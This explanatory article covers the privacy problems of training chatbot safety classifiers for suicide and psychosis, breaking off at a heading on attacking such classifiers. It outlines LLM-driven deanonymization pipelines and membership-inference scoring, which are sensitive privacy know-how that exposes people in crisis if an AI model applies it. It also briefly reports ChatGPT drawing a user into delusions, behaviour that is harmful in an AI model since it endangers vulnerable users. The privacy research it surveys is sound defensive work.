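# Training safety classifiers on sensitive conversations that cannot safely be shared

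## What are safety classifiers for sensitive conversations, and why is their training data scarce?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a message or conversation and estimates whether it belongs to a defined category of harm or risk. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use classifiers alongside the chatbot to find conversations that need more than an ordinary reply. Some categories concern misuse of the service, such as fraud. Others concern the people in the conversation, such as someone who is planning suicide or losing touch with reality, or a child whom an adult is grooming.

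Developers train a classifier on conversations labelled positive if they show the harm it is meant to detect and negative if they do not. Negative examples are easy to find, but positive examples of a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode are rare and are among the most private things people write.

Other kinds of harmful text, such as hate speech, do not have this problem because anyone can collect them from public websites. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to an outsourcing firm in Kenya to be labelled for a toxic-language detector. Much of that text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet, according to a TIME investigation that FlowingData (2023) excerpted. Chatbot conversations, by contrast, are stored in private accounts, and only the company that runs the service can search them.

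Even the company that holds the conversations may not search them for a particular harm at first, which leaves it with no stock of labelled examples. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how often disturbing conversations were taking place, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

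### What a classifier reads and what a flag sets off

The simplest classifier gives a single message a score, for example between 0 and 1, and flags the message if the score is above a threshold the developer chose. A more complex classifier scores a whole conversation, or a user's history across many conversations.

Anthropic describes Claude's suicide and self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags something, a banner appears through which the user can chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their own country. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings.

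Whether a classifier should flag fiction depends on what the flag does. If it only shows a helpline banner, a developer can set a low threshold, because a novelist who sees the banner loses very little, while a person in danger who doesn't see it may lose a great deal. False alarms can do more harm when a flag brings in other people. On teenagers' accounts, OpenAI passes possible signs of serious self-harm to trained reviewers, who may notify a parent, and the information can also go to emergency responders (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced further notifications for eating disorders. If a false alarm leads to a notification, a parent may be told something untrue about their child, or something true that the child had not chosen to share.

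Missed cases also cause harm, and the parent hears nothing when one occurs. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the non-profit Common Sense Media published in October 2026, describes tests on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that the only ones to receive notifications had built up weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. The test doesn't establish whether the classifier failed, because an alert also has to get past a reviewer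 and a delivery system.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all messages, conversations or users that involve the harm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

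For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of several base rates. In a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for about 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages. (The figures for suicide do not count quite the same thing: the one for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users does not.)

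Take one million messages at a base rate of 0.05%. They hold 500 true cases and 999,500 harmless messages. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds very good. It flags 475 of the 500 true cases. It also flags 1% of the harmless messages, which is 9,995. Of 10,470 flags, then, 475 are right, and precision is about 4.5%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

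With recall held at 95%, precision comes out as follows.

| False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 0.05% (suicidal ideation or intent) | Precision at a base rate of 0.01% (psychosis or mania) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 83% | 49% |

OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Psychosis and mania are equally rare, appearing in 0.01% of messages. A classifier that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless messages would still raise slightly more false alarms than true ones.

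Research papers often report a different number, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the base rate. The classifier in the worked example would have an AUC of about 0.97 or better, but nineteen in twenty of its flags would still be wrong. AUC alone is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on live traffic.

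Low base rates also make training data hard to collect. Suppose a developer wants 2,000 positive examples and has people read messages at random. At a base rate of 0.05%, they must read about 4 million messages. At ten seconds each, that takes roughly 11,000 hours, or more than five years for one full-time reader. For psychosis or mania, they must read 20 million. The loss of privacy is at least as bad as the labour, because strangers would be reading millions of messages from people who are almost all not in crisis.

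An existing classifier or a list of keywords can narrow down the messages that people have to label. With the classifier above, labellers would find their 2,000 positives in about 44,000 flagged messages. But they would see only the kinds of cases it already recognises. Messages it misses, such as those that hint at suicide in an unfamiliar idiom or in a language it handles badly, never reach a labeller, so the next classifier will miss them too.

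False positives also distort estimates of the base rate. Counting the flags in the worked example would give a prevalence of 1.05%, 21 times the true figure. OpenAI calls its estimates its current best, warns that they may change materially, and notes that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the result when events are this rare. The worked example is therefore best read as an illustration of scale. If the true rate were twice as high, precision would be about 9% and the developer would face much the same problem.

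These conversations are a small share of the total, but there are many of them. OpenAI has more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer calculated that the company's percentages come to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. A large chatbot company therefore has plenty of positive examples, but it has difficulty finding them, having people read them and justifying keeping them. A university group, small developer or crisis charity that wants to build its own classifier may have no such conversations and depends on others to share them.

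### Why more context helps, and why it exposes more

A single message often doesn't show whether someone is at risk. A question about medication doses may be routine from a student but a warning sign from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they could not face the week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that emerge slowly within a conversation, and others that become clear only when two separate conversations are compared. To carry such signs forward, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier context written by a specially trained model. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

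In OpenAI's internal tests, the updates, which included new training as well as the summaries, improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures measure how well the chatbot replied in difficult conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations, so they are only indirect evidence about a classifier's recall. But context that helps a chatbot notice danger would probably also help a classifier reading the same text. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors in them are also a privacy concern, because a stored note about someone's state of mind can be wrong.

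The details that make a long record informative also make it identifying. One message saying "I can't do this any more" could come from anybody, but two hundred messages will usually mention a job, a town, a family quarrel and a date or two. These are indirect identifiers, which single out a person only in combination, unlike direct identifiers such as a full name or phone number. Deleting the direct identifiers often leaves enough information for re-identification, which means linking the text back to its author or to someone it describes.

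Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks into delusions of saving the world. His transcripts run to more than a million words. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed them with Brooks's permission and reports that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags the chatbot's messages. The transcripts are close to an ideal positive example for a classifier meant to catch a delusion as it builds. But they also record a month of one man's life, and it is hard to see how an editor could anonymise them without removing the slow build-up that the classifier would need to learn.

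Searching by user rather than by message is also more intrusive. At a rate of 0.15% of users, finding 2,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would require reading a week of conversations from about 1.3 million randomly chosen people.

### How much people disclose

Most evidence on what people tell chatbots stays inside the companies that run them. WildChat is a partial exception. It is a public collection of a million conversations from users who agreed to share what they typed in exchange for free access to GPT models. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 English conversations from it, one per IP address. They used a commercial tool to detect personal information and GPT-4 to label sensitive topics, and checked a sample of GPT-4's labels by hand.

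The detector found personal information in over 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's curators had already run one round of automatic removal. Almost 15% involved a sensitive topic that these detectors do not look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Emotions and mental health came up in 2.0% of conversations, healthcare in 4.1%, and personal relationships in 3.3%. In about two thirds of the mental-health conversations, the detector also found a person's name.

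The detector behind the 70% figure counts organisations as well as people, and many of the names belong to characters in stories that users asked the chatbot to write. WildChat's users are also not typical, since some may have gone there to keep a sensitive or forbidden request off their own accounts. The mental-health share is based on only about a hundred conversations. The figures are better evidence that automatic removal misses a lot than of how much the average ChatGPT user gives away.

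One of the mental-health queries came from a user who felt lonely while their parents went through a divorce. That conversation is sensitive but very probably harmless, and conversations like it seem to be far more common than suicidal crises. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate across all traffic can have a much higher rate among people who are sad, grieving or ill. To learn which sensitive conversations are harmless, it needs many of these people's conversations as negative examples, and those are nearly as private as the positive ones.

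### Who could learn what, step by step

Whether a conversation can safely be shared depends on who would see it. For example, a nurse in a small town might tell a chatbot that she plans to end her life and, over an hour, mention her ward, a supervisor's first name and the boating accident that killed her brother.

At first, only the user, a nurse, knows what is in the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Anyone who picks up the nurse's unlocked phone could read her conversation, which also mentions her supervisor and her brother's family without their consent.

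**Storage.** The conversation goes to the company's servers, linked to her account. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of service providers, in the US and around the world. It lets a limited number of authorised staff and providers open conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Anyone who reads the conversation at this step, including an intruder, can learn both what she wrote and who she is.

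Flagging a chat can prolong the privacy risk to the user. Under Anthropic's retention rules of October 2025, the company keeps chats for up to 30 days if the user has not allowed training on them. If its systems flag a chat for a usage-policy violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven years. A suicide-risk score stored with an account number would be health information even after the text is deleted.

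A labeller has to decide whether each conversation is a true case, and clinicians do not always agree. Labelling also exposes users' conversations to human readers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports a similar exposure at OpenAI, which is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, though they rate and criticise the chatbot's answers rather than label data for classifiers. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. It separates chats from the user's ID before any review, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

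A labeller would therefore know what the nurse wrote, usually without knowing who she is. But a labeller from her town might be able to identify her from the ward and the accident. One former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

The labelled conversation joins a few thousand others in a training file, which the classifier's engineers can open, as can anyone who obtains a copy. This file is more dangerous than the general store of conversations because the sensitive ones have already been picked out, and every positive example records a person at a very bad moment. It can also outlast the original conversations. When a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security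 or legal reasons. Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its internal trust and safety models, including any it would otherwise leave out of training.

A deployed classifier outputs scores, not the conversations it was trained on. But someone who can query it, or who has a copy of its parameters, may be able to work out whether a particular conversation was in its training data, an attack known as membership inference. This would be a minor leak for most models, but for a classifier trained to detect people in crisis, learning that someone's conversation was among the positive examples would reveal that the person was in crisis.

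Finally, the company may share the text or the classifier with an **outside partner**, such as a labelling firm, a university, another developer or a crisis service. OpenAI already sends selected portions of content to service providers for data annotation and safety, under confidentiality obligations. A partner with the text can learn whatever a labeller can, and may also have other records to match it against, such as a hospital's staff list or news reports of the accident. A partner with only the classifier can learn what anyone else with the model can. In either case, the company can ask for its files back but cannot check that every copy is gone.

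A conversation cannot safely be shared with a recipient if the recipient could connect the text, or anything computed from it, to a particular person who has not agreed to that, and the sender could not undo the disclosure. By this standard, the nurse's conversation might be safe to show to one vetted clinician on a locked-down machine but not to release as a file that a hundred laboratories can download. Sharing only the trained classifier is not automatically safe either, because the classifier is computed from the text.

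Developers can reduce what each recipient can learn in several ways. They can remove identifiers from the text before anyone else sees it. They can train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record or person can change what a computation releases. They can use federated learning, where devices or institutions compute updates on their own data and send only the updates. They can also replace private records with conversations that a person or a language model invents without drawing on any real one, or generate artificial conversations from real ones under a differential-privacy guarantee.

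## Does removing names and details make a conversation anonymous?

Removing identifiers is the most familiar of these methods, and developers usually try it first. It leaves most of the user's wording intact, which is useful for training a classifier. It also works on one conversation at a time, so a crisis charity with fifty transcripts can use it as easily as OpenAI can.

Direct identifiers are easier to remove than indirect ones because they can be listed. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, names 18 categories to remove from a medical record, such as names, dates and record numbers. Nobody has a complete list of indirect identifiers. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, give nationality, gender, occupation, place of work, date of birth and physical appearance as examples. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive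 Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), which deals with interview transcripts, adds a person's behaviour and experiences. Combining identifiers quickly reduces the number of people they could describe. Latanya Sweeney estimated that zip code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans.

The usual test of whether a combination of details could identify someone is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of indirect identifiers in it, so that someone who knows all of a person's details still can't narrow the search to fewer than k people. The publisher of a table can coarsen its columns, for instance by turning exact ages into ten-year bands, until every group is large enough. A conversation has no columns to coarsen, the detail that singles somebody out might be a dog, a rota or a turn of phrase, and the same fact can appear in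 many wordings. For this reason, attempts to apply k-anonymity to text have mostly proved resource-intensive and impractical, according to *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025).

### Three ways to remove identifiers

Suppose that the nurse in the earlier example writes this:

> It's Dana Whitlock. I do nights on the burns ward at St Elwin's and Carol has put me on the rota for the week my brother's boat went down. I gave my dog to the neighbour yesterday. After Friday nobody will have to cover for me.

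She never mentions suicide. A clinician would still worry, because of the anniversary, the dog and Friday.

**Entity recognition with rules** is the standard method. A small model marks names, places, organisations and dates, and fixed patterns catch text with a regular format, such as phone numbers. The software then replaces each match with a placeholder. Microsoft's Presidio works this way. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset for testing how AI systems respond to veiled expressions of self-harm, replaced named entities and then ran pattern checks for anything missed.

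In **language-model redaction**, a developer instructs a large language model to mask whatever in a text identifies the writer. The model processes each word in context, so it can detect that "burns ward" narrows down who the writer could be, even though it is not a name.

**Iterative rewriting** adds a simulated attacker, a language model call that predicts the writer's age, job, location and other personal details from the text. Another call rewrites the text to prevent those predictions, and the two steps repeat. Robin Staab and colleagues devised the method, and Xin and colleagues ran it for three rounds in their tests.

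The results might look like this. (These are illustrations, and a real tool could do better or worse.)

| Method | What is left of the message |
|---|---|
| Entity recognition with rules | It's [NAME]. I do nights on the burns ward at [ORGANISATION] and [NAME] has put me on the rota for the week my brother's boat went down. I gave my dog to the neighbour [DATE]. After [DATE] nobody will have to cover for me. |
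| Language-model redaction | It's [NAME]. I do nights on [WARD] at [HOSPITAL] and [COLLEAGUE] has put me on the rota for the week my brother's boat went down. I gave my dog to the neighbour yesterday. After Friday nobody will have to cover for me. |
| Iterative rewriting | I work shifts, and I'm down to work around the anniversary of a loss in my family. I've given away something I cared about. Soon nobody will have to cover for me. |

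The first two methods leave in the mention of the boat, and anyone from the town would know whose brother was on it. Entity recognition also removes "yesterday" and "Friday", which show how urgent the message is. Only the rewritten version would be hard to trace, but it is the weakest training example of the three. Another round of rewriting might reduce it to "I'm struggling at work after a bereavement", which describes many people who are in no danger. If the developer keeps the positive label on that sentence, the classifier will learn to flag messages that only express grief.

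Other conversations have the same overlap between details that identify a person and details that signal risk. A crisis often follows an event that other people know about, such as a death, an arrest or a divorce, and intent often shows in a concrete act on a particular day.

Rewriting can also change what a conversation is evidence of. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) warns that an unconstrained rewrite of a psychiatric history may turn persecutory delusions into grandiose ones, or add hallucinations that the patient never had. Replacing names with placeholders can also make the text less useful for training. *Psy-Insight* (2025), which presents a set of counselling dialogues, found that models trained on the text performed worse when real names were masked. It used roles and common names instead, such as "client" or "Mary", which keeps the text natural but would not remove identifying details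 like the boat.

### How much the tools miss

Developers have usually scored these tools by the share of listed identifiers they remove. That score counts a missed gender and a missed date of birth equally, although a date of birth does far more to identify someone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often the remaining text still points to one person.

The researchers started from real US census records, which hold nine indirect identifiers such as state, date of birth, race, marital status and occupation. For each test case, they picked five of the nine and kept the record only if those five would identify the right person in the US population with a probability above 90%. They added one made-up direct identifier, such as a phone number or an address, and had GPT-4.1 write a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting that included the details.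 There were 100 records, and the details were plainly stated, obfuscated (through slang, odd formatting or partial masking) or only implied.

Each tool then cleaned the text, and GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, guessed the details from what was left. A correctly guessed direct identifier counted as re-identification. Otherwise, Krčo and colleagues estimated how many people in the US share the correctly guessed indirect identifiers, and counted the person as re-identified if the estimate was below five. British health-data guidance uses the same threshold (k = 5).

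The table shows the share of people re-identified for some of the 12 tools and for iterative rewriting, which Krčo and colleagues tested separately.

| Tool | Plainly stated | Obfuscated | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure's detector | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
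| Iterative rewriting, given the exact list of details to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative rewriting, given Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The tools caught most direct identifiers when details were plain, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. But many of the entity-recognition tools also missed direct identifiers when details were obfuscated. This is a problem for chat logs, since people in distress probably don't type their phone numbers in a standard format. The tools helped least with implied details. The attacker's success rate there was the lowest in the row, at 28%, but it was only 32% on the untouched text.

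Azure's low figures came partly from over-redaction. It often deleted entities that identified nobody, and its output kept less of the original wording than the language models' output did. Iterative rewriting did very well when someone specified exactly what to hide, but otherwise did no better than ordinary tools. A developer cleaning crisis conversations can't specify this, because nobody knows in advance that the identifying detail in the next one will be a boat. In texts with no direct identifiers, Presidio's failure rate rose to 60% as the number of plainly stated indirect identifiers went from three to nine, and a month of conversations may contain dozens. On plainly stated details, Presidio failed on 48% of English texts, 88% of Spanish texts and 86% of Chinese texts, while the failure rates of Azure and GPT-4.1 held steady across languages.

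These percentages don't measure the risk for an average chatbot user, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whose details make them close to unique. "Re-identified" also means only that few other people fit the details, not that anyone found a name. The benchmark is better for comparing tools than for predicting what would happen to a particular file.

Hospitals have been removing identifiers from real records for much longer, and of the well-studied kinds of text, their notes are the closest to a crisis conversation. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested de-identification tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Stanford's purpose-built tool, TiDE, caught 75.9% of them, though without the list of each patient's known details that it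 normally uses. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 96.0%, which still left 211 identifiers, or about two per note.

Of those misses, 61 were local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation, the name of a building, or an internal pager number. Adding such categories to the instructions recovered 48 of the 61. The annotators had overlooked local identifiers too. The model masked 414 items that the human labels did not include, and an expert who checked 49 of these found that all were genuine identifiers. Recall measured against human labels can therefore be higher than true recall.

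A hospital can list its own abbreviations, but a chatbot company would need a similar list for every school, workplace and gaming group its users mention. Tools developed at one institution also tend to work poorly at others. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one set of clinical notes and found only 39% of the names in another set, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues found that a language model could pick out some of the rare facts that identify a patient indirectly, but many of the details it flagged posed no real risk. Masking everything such a model flagged would also remove much of the useful text.

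### Attackers with a search engine

Even when only one person fits a description, identifying them requires finding a matching record with a name on it. Until recently, that took a skilled investigator hours per person. With language models that can search the web, it now takes little effort.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed links, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a search agent. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so an attacker could try every conversation in a file of 2,000 positive examples for at most $8,000.

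In a second experiment, they matched forum accounts against a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles, which let them see where the power comes from. The attack has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns a person's posts into a summary of their demographics, interests, writing style and passing disclosures.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
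3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the best candidates with the evidence and picks one.
4. **Calibrate.** The model attaches a confidence score to each match, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

The attack found 45.1% of the people when the cut-off was set so that 99% of its matches were right. A version of the older method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used to identify people in a set of Netflix film ratings found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since search alone found 4.4%.

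The people in these tests had publicly linked their two accounts, and Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They argue that the attack should still make few wrong guesses on harder targets, even if it identifies a smaller share of people. On one harder task, linking the accounts of Reddit users across film communities, the attack identified 2.8% of people at the same 99% precision.

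The 1,250 interviews about work that Anthropic published in December 2025 are closer to the present problem. Like chatbot logs, they are conversations between a person and an AI, and Anthropic redacted some details before publishing them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. For six of the 24, a language model with web search found the publication. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists, and their agent proposed names for 11. They judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile.

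Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names to check these matches against. Li compared every proposed match with the publication and accepted it only when methods, timelines and team composition agreed in detail. Some of the six publications were single-author theses, which point to one person, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of either experiment can't be fully verified. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

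In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later tried to match all 1,250 interviews to names. They accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four independent runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. This is probably the most useful single figure for a mixed group of professionals. The rate was higher among scientists, whose work is indexed online, than among the general workforce.

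To work around the missing names, Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified just under half of these people. Wen and Li then ran Presidio on 143 interviews in which at least one of their 12 attackers had identified the person. At least one attacker could still do so in 85.3% of them. Presidio had altered only 0.42% of the characters, because people were identifiable from ordinary phrasing that contains few names to mask, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a length of time.

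Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the attackers' average success from 75.1% to 34.2%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A small model trained on records of earlier attacks to recognize phrases that had identified people did about as well by deleting 2.6% of the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a language model finds searchable phrases and makes them vaguer while preserving the interview's main topic. This suits an interview about office software, where the speaker's employer can be obscured without losing the main topic, but in the nurse's message the identifying detail, the boat, is the main topic.

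### Readers who already know the story

Almost everyone in these tests had a public profile. Most people in crisis conversations, such as a teenager writing about self-harm, have no public profile or have one that contains nothing they told the chatbot. Even among Wen and Li's public figures, the chance of a confident and correct identification averaged 51% for professors, who have publication lists, but 6% for actors, whose credits overlap with those of the rest of the cast. A stranger with a search engine would therefore probably fail to identify the person in most crisis conversations, and the success rate may well be lower than the 3.4% for professionals talking about their jobs. Some people would still be exposed, especially those whose crisis made the local news.

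This reply does not apply to people who know the writer. Sisters, ex-partners and colleagues don't need a public profile to recognise the writer, because they already know the details a stranger would have to look up. They also stand to learn more than a stranger would. Sophie Rottenberg, the young woman described earlier who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, was hiding them from the people who could have recognised her. In cases of abuse, the person most able to recognise a conversation may be the abuser.

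Xin and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the record, and looks for the closest match in the dataset. In WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, the attacker found the right record 97% of the time in the original text, 82% after cleaning with Azure's tool and 65% after iterative rewriting. For patient descriptions, the figures were 92%, 79% and 54%.

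Xin and colleagues also measured how much of the original record the attacker could then learn. After Azure's tool, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information in the patient descriptions, compared with 85% from the untouched text, so the tool had removed about an eighth of what an acquaintance could find out. Iterative rewriting reduced the figure to 47%, but it also lowered a language model's accuracy on medical questions about the patients from 69% to 62%. A model that saw no description scored 44%.

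The simulation favours the attacker because the three facts came from the record itself, so they were always relevant, and the person was always in the dataset. A real sister would not know whether the nurse's conversation was in the file, and some of what she knows would not appear in it, but a brother's death and a rehomed dog are the kind of thing she would know. The simulated patients were also fictional, since their descriptions come from medical exam questions.

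Human judges reached similar conclusions. Lim and Kim asked five psychiatrists to rate rewritten case histories from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the text to a particular person. Histories that a language model rewrote under careful instructions, with a second pass to catch anything the first missed, averaged 2.8. Those rewritten with Lim and Kim's own method averaged 1.54. Their method breaks a history into a diagram of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and time gaps, changes the circumstances around each symptom without changing the diagram, and then writes a new text. The psychiatrists' diagnoses fitted the new versions about as well as the originals.

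That is the most encouraging result for keeping the clinical content while hiding the person's identity. But each comparison used only ten textbook cases, and the psychiatrists were estimating risk rather than trying to recognise someone they knew. Rare diagnoses still made cases identifiable. A classifier for suicidal crisis also needs different information than a diagnosis does. Changing the circumstances might replace the dog and the Friday deadline with something harmless, which would leave the diagnosis intact but could remove details the classifier needs.

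There is also reassuring evidence that insiders don't always recognise the people in de-identified text. In a small hospital test, doctors read de-identified discharge summaries of 86 patients from their own wards. They thought they recognised the patient in about 5% of the documents, and were wrong every time. However, discharge summaries are drier than confessions to a chatbot, and the de-identification tool had replaced real names with realistic false ones, which may have misled the doctors.

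Charpentier and Lison's results also show how much re-identification depends on what the attacker already has. They masked details in biographies, court rulings and artificial clinical notes, then had a language model fill them back in. When the attacker's background documents included the unmasked original, the model restored about 80% of the details in the biographies exactly. Without the original, it restored fewer than 10%. For the court rulings, when the model had only general background material, the right name was among its ten best guesses, out of 127 candidates, in about a third of cases. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), a newer reasoning model restored 15% of the details in the court rulings with general material and 57% with the originals. An attacker who already has the original can learn little more than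 that the developer labelled it a positive example.

This suggests that who can read the conversations matters as much as which tool removes the details. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of health research, treats removal as one layer of protection among several and describes British "secure data environments", where approved researchers work on records inside a controlled system. Masking the nurse's name and hospital helps under those conditions. If anyone can download the file, the masking has to hold for as long as copies exist. Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as their unfinished papers are published. Similarly, an inquest report next year could link a name to a message that nobody outside the town can trace today.

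## Can a finished classifier reveal whose conversations trained it?

A developer may keep its conversations on a locked-down machine but still want to share the classifier trained on them, or let other companies query it. The classifier stores numbers called parameters, not the text of the conversations. Training repeatedly adjusts these parameters until the classifier labels the training conversations correctly, which can leave traces of individual conversations in the parameters.

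Most training examples have little individual effect on the finished classifier. Many people in crisis write some version of "I want to kill myself tonight", and a classifier trained on all but one of those messages would still label the missing one correctly. The nurse's message about the rota, the boat and the dog is harder to classify because she never mentions suicide, and plenty of people complain about their shifts and rehome a pet without being in danger. If nothing else in the training data links these details to risk, the classifier can label her message correctly only by learning that particular message, which is called memorization.

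Vitaly Feldman showed that when data contain many unusual cases, a model may have to memorize rare or noisy examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, a result that *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) summarises. Crisis conversations probably include many unusual cases, so a developer who prevents all memorization may lose some recall on the veiled, oddly worded ones that a keyword list would also miss.

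### Why membership alone is revealing

A membership inference attack only confirms that a text the attacker already has was in the training data. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) are sceptical of these attacks in general, but they accept that revealing membership can itself violate privacy when everyone in the dataset has something confidential in common. They give mental-health studies and addiction treatment as examples.

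The positive examples for a distress classifier are such a dataset. Suppose the nurse's former husband finds her message in a notes app but doesn't know whether she sent it or whether anybody took it seriously. If he could confirm that it was among the positive examples, he would learn that she sent it to the chatbot and that the company or its labellers judged her to be in distress, which he could use in a custody dispute.

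### Two scores

Write f(x)_y for the probability that classifier f gives to label y when it reads text x. The simplest attack, the loss attack, uses the score

log f(x)_y

and guesses that texts with high scores were in the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. The trouble is that a model is also confident about easy texts it has never seen. The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this with a reference classifier, f_ref, which the attacker trains on similar data that do not include the text:

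log f(x)_y − log f_ref(x)_y

The difference is large when the target is much more confident than a comparable model would be. The example below uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Text, with the label "distress" | In the training data? | f(x)_y | f_ref(x)_y | Loss score | Likelihood-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement of suicidal intent | No | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
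| The nurse's message | Yes | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.83 |

The loss attack identifies the wrong text as training data, while the likelihood-ratio attack correctly identifies the nurse's message, because a model that had not trained on that message would probably have classified it as harmless.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced the full version of the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It uses many reference models, some trained on the candidate text and some not. The attacker fits a bell curve to the scores from each group and checks which curve the target's score fits better. Carlini and colleagues also argued for judging attacks by how many members they find at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because an attack with respectable average accuracy may be unable to identify anyone with confidence. By that measure, their attack was ten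 times as powerful as earlier ones.

### An attack on safety classifiers

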